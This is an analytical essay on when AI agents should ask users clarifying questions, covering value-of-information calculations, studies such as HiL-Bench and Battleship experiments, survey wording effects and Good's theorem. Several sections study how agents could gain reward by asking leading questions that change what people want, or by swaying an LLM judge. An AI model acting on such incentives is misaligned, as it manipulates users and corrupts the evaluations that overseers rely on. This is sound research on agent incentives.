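Write θ for what the user might want, a for a final act such as booking a particular flight, and U(θ, a) for how well the act suits that want. At each turn the agent goes through six steps:

1. The language model reads the conversation and gives each possible θ a probability, b(θ).
2. The agent finds the value of acting now, V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a).
3. The model writes a few candidate questions with yes/no or multiple-choice answers.
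4. For each question q and each θ, the model predicts what a user with that want would reply. Averaging over b(θ) gives the probability of each reply y.
5. The agent adds each imagined reply to the conversation and has the model estimate the probabilities again. Call the new ones b_y.
6. The agent computes the question's net value, Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b) − c, where c is the cost to the user of answering.

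If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it, hears the real reply and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

In the running example, the net value is 9 − 6 − 1 = 2, so the agent asks. Suppose the person's mistakes on different occasions are unrelated. After a reply of "A", asking again is worth nothing, because A would remain the more likely version even if the second reply were "B". After a reply of "B", asking again is worth 0.43, which is less than the fee. The agent therefore asks once and delivers.

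Because the agent looks only one question ahead, it can miss questions that help in combination. If it is 95 percent sure that the person wants A, no single reply changes what it delivers, but two replies of "B" would raise the probability of B to 0.81. With a fee of 0.1, asking once and then again after a "B" would add about 0.2 to the expected score. The agent doesn't ask the first question because that question has no value on its own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose assistant also looks one step ahead, acknowledge this limitation.

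### Tests in four domains

Dong and colleagues tried the method on two guessing games and two more practical tasks. In the first game, the agent identifies one of 100 animals for 1 point. In the second, it picks one of 15 diseases for 10 points, working from real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third task, it sees five of a user's past flight choices and predicts which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the fourth, it shops on a simulated website after the researchers cut details from the request, leaving something like "buy a t-shirt".

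The researchers tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash against four rival agents. One never asked questions, another asked a fixed number, a third let the model choose when to ask, and a fourth kept asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The researchers tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and compared their untuned method with whichever setting did best. They report that it matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions.

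The largest gain, 1.36 points, comes from testing Gemini on the two guessing games with five different penalties per question. The published figures are consistent with a combined score out of 20 for ten animal games and one diagnosis.

| Cost of a question | Best rival | Value-of-information agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
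| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never asks) | −0.96 | −0.96 |

This gain occurs at the middle cost, not in the "high-cost settings" the abstract describes, and the method lost at the two highest costs. At 0.20 it did worse than never asking. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects the reply to be worth the cost, so on average it would not do worse than never asking. Gemini therefore probably overestimated the value of the replies. Step 5 allows this error because the model guesses its new probabilities instead of deriving them from the old ones by Bayes' rule. The size of the lead is also uncertain, because a fuller set of results for the same model, games and cost of 0.05 gives the method 4.05 points and the best rival 3.79.

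The results for flights are clearer. When the penalty for asking was 0.01, GPT-4.1 earned an average reward of 0.36 after about 1.5 questions, while the agent that asked a fixed number of questions needed four to earn as much.

Two sample games illustrate why a confidence threshold is a poor substitute for the full calculation. The threshold doesn't account for the fact that a wrong diagnosis loses ten times as many points as a wrong animal guess. In the medical game, the agent with a 90 percent threshold stopped at the ninth question with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent went on to the thirteenth and got it right. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though the model was only 55 percent confident. The threshold agent took 17 questions to give the same answer.

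### A fixed intention behind the reply

In this method, a question can affect what the user says but not what the user wants. The predicted reply depends on both q and θ, so the question's wording can affect it. But θ doesn't depend on q, and earlier questions change only the agent's beliefs about θ. The tasks also fix θ in advance, since the animal, the disease, the product in the shopping benchmark and the user's taste in flights all exist before the conversation starts. When the model simulates replies in the animal game, it receives one question and a list of animals, with no record of earlier questions. In the flight task, the opening message for two of the rival agents has the user state, "My preferences are fixed".

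The user's intention is fixed in the sense that the agent cannot affect it, but the agent doesn't know what it is, so a reply can still have value.

The same assumption means the calculation assigns no value to influence. As with a direct learner, a leading question that always gets the reply "A" has no value, provided the model predicts the replies correctly. Nor does a sales pitch that would change what the person wants, because the calculation cannot represent such a change. But if a question did change what a real person wanted, the agent would wrongly conclude that it had discovered what the person wanted all along.

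Dong and colleagues left influence out of their model of the user, but their aim was not to remove an incentive to manipulate people. Training an agent on an objective that excludes its influence is a different method. Their results support the claim that an answer can be worth asking for even when the agent does not affect it. They give no evidence on whether an agent trained on one of the objectives in the earlier sections would ask.

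Other studies also assume that what the user wants is fixed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues sample the user's intention before the conversation begins. They also give the assistant a different model of the user from the one that generates the replies. This tests whether the assistant can cope with misjudging how people answer, but not whether it can cope with people changing their minds. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), the simulated user answers from a preset list of preferences and says it has no preference about anything else.

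### Informative questions and useful ones

A hidden game board is an especially clear example of a fact that questions cannot change. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) built a cooperative version of Battleship in which a captain has up to 40 shots to sink the ships on an 8 × 8 grid. The captain may also ask up to 15 questions, which a partner who sees the whole board answers yes or no. They recorded 126 games played by 42 people, then had language models play the captain on the same boards.

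Their improved captain keeps a sample of the boards that are still possible. It assumes that the partner answers wrongly one time in ten, the error rate in the running example. It picks the question that should reveal most about the board, but asks it only if

0.95 × (best chance of a hit after the answer) > best chance of a hit now.

These methods raised the win rate of Llama-4-Scout, a weak model, from 8 to 82 percent in comparisons with people on the same board. Its win rate against GPT-5 rose from 0 to 67 percent, at about a hundredth of GPT-5's running cost.

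Better questions alone contributed little of this improvement. When Llama-4-Scout picked the most informative question, the share of its questions that could reveal nothing fell from 18.5 to 0.2 percent, but its aim hardly improved until it also chose its shots using the same probabilities. The strongest players, people and GPT-5, asked about 8 questions a game, while the weaker models without help asked 14 or 15.

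Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two standards on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the team's value-of-information assistant but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone who prefers non-dairy milk, the team's assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's hidden preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

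### Whose uncertainty counts

All these calculations average over the people the agent might be serving, and a question that isn't worth asking on average may matter a great deal to someone unusual. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this mathematically. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each of the user's preferences differs from their group's with probability p. The language model asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, getting B wrong. The user's utility is n − k − B.

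With ten preferences, a flip rate of 0.1 and two equally large groups, guessing without asking yields 5 on average. One question usually reveals the user's group and raises the average to 7.38, but a second lowers it to 6.56. If one group contains 90 percent of users, guessing yields 8.2 and one question lowers that to 7.38, so the best policy is to ask nothing. That policy yields an average of 9 for users in the large group and 1 for users in the small group.

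Park and colleagues therefore also consider objectives that give more weight to users who do badly. They tested these on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, subtracting 0.3 from utility for each question asked. Four questions gave the highest average utility, but the best number rose to nine and then ten as the objective put more weight on equality. In the mathematical model, an extreme aversion to inequality can lower the best number again, because each question also subtracts from the utility of the worst-off users.

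### Agents that ask too little

Most deployed agents decide whether to ask a question from habits acquired in training, without explicitly calculating its value, and the evidence suggests they often ask too little. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential details in each. The agent could ask a simulated human, who gave a missing detail only when asked about it. Guesses were unlikely to succeed. The table gives the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

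| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The two GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing. Gemini asked about more of the missing information, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant, so an agent can ask unnecessary questions and still miss necessary ones in the same task. Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Every model solved fewer than 10 percent of the programming tasks when it had to ask for the missing information.

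Trinh and colleagues blame training and benchmarks that reward finished tasks and give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question. The running example fits this explanation. If every training job states which version the person wants, asking only loses the fee, so an agent trained on those jobs will learn not to ask. It may then fail to ask about a vague order, where the question is worth 2.

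Two other findings are consistent with this, though neither isolates the cause. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reviews evidence that models trained on automatically checked answers often stop declining to answer and make confident claims instead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked for very few clarifications at higher reasoning effort. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

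### How the reward changes the number of questions

Reinforcement learning can also teach agents to ask. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other.

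If the reward doesn't penalize questions, though, training can produce too many of them. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter model with simulated users who gave vague instructions. The reward had up to three parts: success at the task, a penalty for questions that were hard to answer, and credit for following the user's preferences for how to interact. The scores below are for finding the relevant code in a software project.

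| Reward | Task score | Sessions with low user effort | Sessions that followed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Without the penalty, the agent asked more and more questions that users couldn't answer or had to research. The penalized agent went from asking in half of the sessions with a vague request to asking in all of them, and still seldom asked when the request was precise.

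The reward doesn't remove the incentive to influence people. For 14 of the 20 preferences, a language model playing the user judges whether the agent complied, so an agent that could sway that judge would score higher.

A model's behavior also depends on how it is rewarded. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), models rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like an ideal planner, while models rewarded at each step behaved most like an agent that calculates the value of information one step ahead. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) separates the reward for asking at the right time from the reward for asking something useful. With only the timing reward, the model asked more often but less productively. With only the usefulness reward, it asked useful questions but rarely. The model was trained with a simulated user who cooperates and answers accurately.

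Sun and colleagues also tested their agent with 33 people with programming experience. The agent asked questions in 98 percent of sessions, compared with 35 percent for GPT-5 and the untrained model. Participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79 percent of the agent's sessions, but some complained that it asked too many questions or generic ones, and that it kept repeating itself when they couldn't supply a detail.

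## When asking changes the answer

The case for asking a neutral question assumes that the person's answer already exists and doesn't depend on how the agent asks. Survey researchers have known for more than eighty years that wording can change answers. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 75 percent of Americans said no when asked whether to allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54 percent said yes when asked whether to forbid them. Changing the verb shifted the result by 21 points, although forbidding something and not allowing it are the same policy.

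The order of questions can also change the answers. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters from abroad and let them report the news as they saw it. The share who said yes was 36 percent when this question came first and 73 percent when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters.

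Later research, including *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, suggests that people translate similar attitudes into different answers depending on which of Rugg's two verbs a question uses. Someone mildly opposed to the speeches may be unwilling to allow them but also find forbidding them too drastic. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) also finds, across studies, that people are more likely to answer "no" than "yes" when a question uses "forbid".

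### Settled, distorted and created views

A question can reveal a view the person already holds. It can also distort how the person reports that view, as the word "forbid" seems to do. Or it can create a view where the person had none.

When a question's wording distorts a person's reply, the reply is still evidence, and an agent that knows how the wording distorts it can allow for that. The problem is harder when the question creates the view it asks about, because there is no single potential answer to learn, only one for each way of asking. In a well-known type of experiment, people choose one option over another and then rate the rejected option higher on a numerical scale. A list of what a person would say under every possible wording would stay the same whichever wording the agent chose, but no answer on it would count as what the person wanted all along.

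Suppose the person in the running example has no preference between A and B, and comes to want whichever version they name. A neutral question gets "A" and "B" equally often, while a leading one always gets "A". B takes 2 points more effort to make, which adds an average of 1 point of effort if the assistant asks the neutral question. An assistant scored on what the person ends up wanting therefore expects 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 from the neutral question and 10 − 1 = 9 from the leading one. It asks the leading question and so chooses the person's preference, as the child in the career example chose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. Designers could define the target as the answer to one standard question, but then their wording would decide what the person wants.

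Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in the human ratings that developers use to train language models. In one dataset, they found 44 cases where the same person gave an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 to having no real attitude, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to mistakes in the rating process and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

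Those figures describe only the inconsistent ratings. In a second dataset, people rated the harmfulness of requests that meant the same thing in different words. About 71 percent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Most ratings were therefore fairly steady, but the unsteady ones don't average out, because the less consistent raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving those raters out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests.

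Consistency is an imperfect test of whether a view is settled. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give steady answers to a question the researchers didn't intend. Inconsistency is also ambiguous. King and Jenke (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, ask whether it arises because respondents have no preferences or because researchers use flawed measures.

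### Asking more than once

An agent could try to find out which case it faces by asking several times in different ways. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, explains why this is difficult. A one-step hypothetical is a question about a situation the person hasn't considered before. In the example, an agent asks what someone would pay for a small violin, varying the time of day and the description. The prices average about 5.5, but they depend on the hour and on whether the agent accurately describes the violin as "handmade". With enough answers, the agent could consider whether the morning or evening prices represent the person better, and whether the liking for handmade things is deep or passing.

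Armstrong argues that a real agent would get only one or two answers before its questions changed the person's attitude to the violin, making further answers "tainted". A reader asks in a comment whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones, since people's opinions usually become more valid when they think for longer.

Either could be right, depending on the person. If they already had a price in mind, the first answer is the best evidence of it, and later ones may drift from it. If the first answer was a guess, the questions may have helped them work out what the violin is worth to them. The agent hears two different prices in both cases, so the answers alone don't show which case applies. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong answers "a bit of both" to the question of whether such hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose.

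Some evidence suggests that questions have lasting effects. Experiments on consumers have found that even hypothetical questions bias people's later decisions, apparently without their noticing. Choosing between things may also change how much people like them. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* accepts that the usual test of this is flawed, but argues that the results as a whole remain informative. MacIver (2014) raises the related objection that the axioms of decision theory treat preferences as instantaneous, although any procedure for eliciting them takes time.

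Armstrong suggests that an agent could make better use of a single answer by learning from other valuations how the time of day and certain key words affect the prices this person gives. It could then correct for those effects, but only if it modeled them accurately.

### A leading question in the running example

The leading questions considered so far either always got the reply "A" or had effects the assistant couldn't fully determine. Suppose instead that the assistant knows how people respond to "You'd like A, wouldn't you?" People who prefer A always say "A", while people who prefer B say "B" half the time and go along with the suggestion the other half.

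The person replies "A" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. After that reply, the probability that A is right is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The person replies "B" with probability 0.2, and B is then certain to be right. Following the reply scores 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 8, compared with 9 for the neutral question. The 1-point fee reduces these scores to 7 and 8.

An assistant that assumes wording has no effect treats both kinds of reply as 90 percent reliable. It expects 8 points after the fee from either question, so it has no reason to prefer one. If the leading question has a slightly lower fee, the assistant asks that one and loses almost a point on average.

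The same assumption makes the assistant overconfident. After receiving "A" in reply to the leading question, it assigns a probability of 0.93 to A being right. If a perfect check were available but deducted 1 point, the assistant would skip it, because it would value the check at about 0.7 points when the true value is 2.5.

The error can also spread to later jobs. Suppose the assistant always asks the leading question and records the replies, 80 percent of which are "A". If it still assumes that replies are 90 percent reliable, it will conclude that 87.5 percent of people prefer A, since 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. It then expects to score 8.75 by delivering A without asking, and values a reply at 0.25, which is less than the fee. It stops asking, delivers A to everyone and actually scores 6.

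An agent can avoid these errors and still have no incentive to influence people if it accurately predicts how its wording affects replies and its objective gives it no credit for changing what people want or say. For example, if the score depends on the preference the person had beforehand, the assistant expects 7 from the leading question and 8 from the neutral one, so it asks the neutral one. It predicts that the leading question would get more people to say "A", but it gains nothing from that. Designers can therefore score an agent as if it didn't influence people while still letting it predict its influence accurately.

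Some objectives make an agent ignore how its question affects the reply, even when its beliefs are accurate. Under a path-specific objective that protects the reply, the assistant plans as if it will hear the default reply, whatever it asks. The table assumes that the default policy asks the neutral question.

| Assistant | Expects from neutral question | Expects from leading question | Expects from silence | What it does | Real average |
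|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes wording has no effect | 8 | 8 | 6 | asks either question | 8 or 7 |
| Predicts the effect, scored on the original preference | 8 | 7 | 6 | asks the neutral question | 8 |
| Predicts the effect, but plans with the default reply | 8 | 8 | 9 | stays silent | 6 |

Designers might instead try to screen out leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026) grades AI interviewers' questions and defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, embeds presuppositions or evaluates the person's response. A screen based on this definition would catch "You'd like A, wouldn't you?" but might miss both of Rugg's questions, which contain no obvious presupposition or evaluation.

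### Conversations that change people's minds

The calculation above assumes that people who go along with the leading question still prefer B. If they come to prefer A, the assistant hears the same replies, but each reply now matches what the person wants. Following the replies scores 10 when measured by people's final preferences and 8 when measured by their original ones. After the fee, an assistant scored on final preferences expects 9 from the leading question and chooses it over the neutral one.

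Recent experiments show that conversations with AI can change people's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a language model. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted their views by 2.94 percentage points more than a static message did, a 41 percent larger effect. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. The total shift was therefore about 10 points in each case. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, so at least that part probably wasn't just a momentary change in how people reported their opinions.

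*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds sizable effects on political behaviour as well, from conversations averaging 7 minutes. The effects may depend on how settled a person's view is. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, people with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views became entrenched. These experiments tested attempts at persuasion, which are likely to have larger effects than neutral questions.

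*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary clarifying questions. In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, and half of them answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation. Each participant saw one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, one faulty plan for a smart lock had a two-week delivery time when the lock had to be installed within a week.

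| Recommendation | Accepted unchanged without questions | Accepted unchanged after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They felt the assistant understood them better. They were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part of the plan that a question had covered (60 percent) than when it was elsewhere (43 percent).

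This matters if designers score an assistant on whether people accept its work. Suppose acceptance in the running example follows the rates in the table and is worth 10 points. Delivering A without asking scores 5.22. Asking the neutral question and following the reply scores 7.36 before the fee. Asking, ignoring the reply and delivering A scores 6.64, so most of the gain from asking doesn't come from the information in the reply. After the fee, asking still adds 0.42 points even if the assistant ignores the reply. This assumes that people become more accepting even when the assistant doesn't use their answers. The recommendations in the experiment always followed people's answers, so the experiment measured the combined effect of questions and tailoring.

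### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a free observation never lowers the expected utility of a later decision. The proof relies on the inequality used earlier to show why free information cannot hurt. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, and states the assumptions behind Good's proof.

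One assumption is that making the observation doesn't affect the world in any relevant way. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, Abbott asks whether the match is dry. Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.

To see where the proof fails, write w for the person's preference, r for the reply, d for the delivery, u for the points it earns and c for the cost of asking. The best scores are:

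Without asking: max_d Σ_w P(w | silent) u(d, w)

With asking: Σ_r max_d Σ_w P(w, r | ask) u(d, w) − c

Good's proof requires P(w | ask) to equal P(w | silent). If asking changes what people prefer, the two lines describe different populations, and the inequality no longer connects them. One can still split the value of asking into parts by adding a third quantity, the best score from asking and then ignoring the reply. In this derivation, all three scores exclude the fee:

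value of asking = (score using the reply − score ignoring the reply) + (score ignoring the reply − score without asking) − c

The first bracket is the value of the information, which, by Good's argument, is never negative. The second is the influence of the question itself, which can be positive or negative.

Suppose 95 percent of people are happy with A if nobody asks, but a question makes them compare the versions, and half then prefer B. Asking deducts no points in itself. Delivering A without asking scores 9.5, while asking and following a reply that is right nine times in ten scores 9. Delivering A regardless of the reply would score 5, so the information is worth 9 − 5 = 4 points. But asking also lowered the score for delivering A from 9.5 to 5, a loss of 4.5 points, so the net effect of the question is a loss of half a point.

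The same split shows what goes wrong when an objective rewards influence.

| Question in the running example | Information | Influence | Fee | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Leading, changes only the reply | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Leading, changes the preference, scored on the final preference | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Leading, changes the preference, scored on the original preference | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

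If the objective counts a question's influence on the person's preference, the leading question scores highest, even though it provides less information than the neutral one. Scoring by the person's original preference removes that influence and keeps the value of the information.

### When the decision to look is itself evidence

An agent can prefer to avoid free information even when gathering it changes nothing. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the news would be that you had chosen it, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so this theory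 recommends taking both.

Skyrms adds to Newcomb's problem the offer of a free look inside the closed box. Someone who follows evidential decision theory would refuse, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the predictor left the closed box empty. Skyrms argues that causal decision theory avoids this problem and preserves Good's theorem, provided that looking is really free and only gives information about the state of the world.

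Maher (1990) shows in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* that causal decision theory can also imply that a decision maker should refuse a free observation. This can happen when an act is evidence for a state that it does nothing to cause, and the decision maker knows they will use causal decision theory for their later choices. If they can control those later choices, the theory never implies that they should refuse.

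Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a simple case of this kind. A predictor has put $1 in a black box if it predicted that you would check whether it is raining, and $2 in a white box if it predicted that you wouldn't. The other box is empty. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't check, you take the white box and expect $1. If you check, you become confident that the predictor foresaw it, so you take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by your present beliefs. So according to causal decision theory, you shouldn't check, even though the weather is irrelevant to the money. If you could commit to the white box beforehand, checking would do no harm, as Maher's result implies. Schwarz takes such cases as a reason to doubt Skyrms's argument.

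An ordinary question to a customer has little in common with these puzzles, unless the customer has already acted on a prediction of whether the assistant would ask. It can much more easily fail as Costello's test did, by changing what it was meant to find out. Learning the answer can also spoil an experience. In another of Schwarz's examples, a reader stops enjoying a crime novel after finding out who the villain is. Similarly, an assistant choosing a surprise present would ruin the surprise by asking the person what they want.

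Good's theorem has other conditions too. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories for them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, consider an observer who can't tell exactly what they have seen. A clock has a single hand and 60 unmarked positions, and a glance locates the hand only to within one position. A bet on whether the position is odd or even costs 60 cents and pays $1. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the observer bets on even and loses. The observer would lose in the same way at every other position, so it would be better not to look. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work this way.

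Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle: a rational agent makes its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Asking is one way to do this, but the agent need not learn the answer. In the running example, the assistant could send both versions and let the person keep one. If people always kept the version they preferred, this would score 10 minus the penalty for the extra version, which beats the neutral question when that penalty is below 2 points. The assistant would also avoid having to choose how to word a question, although seeing the versions side by side might affect which one the person comes to prefer.
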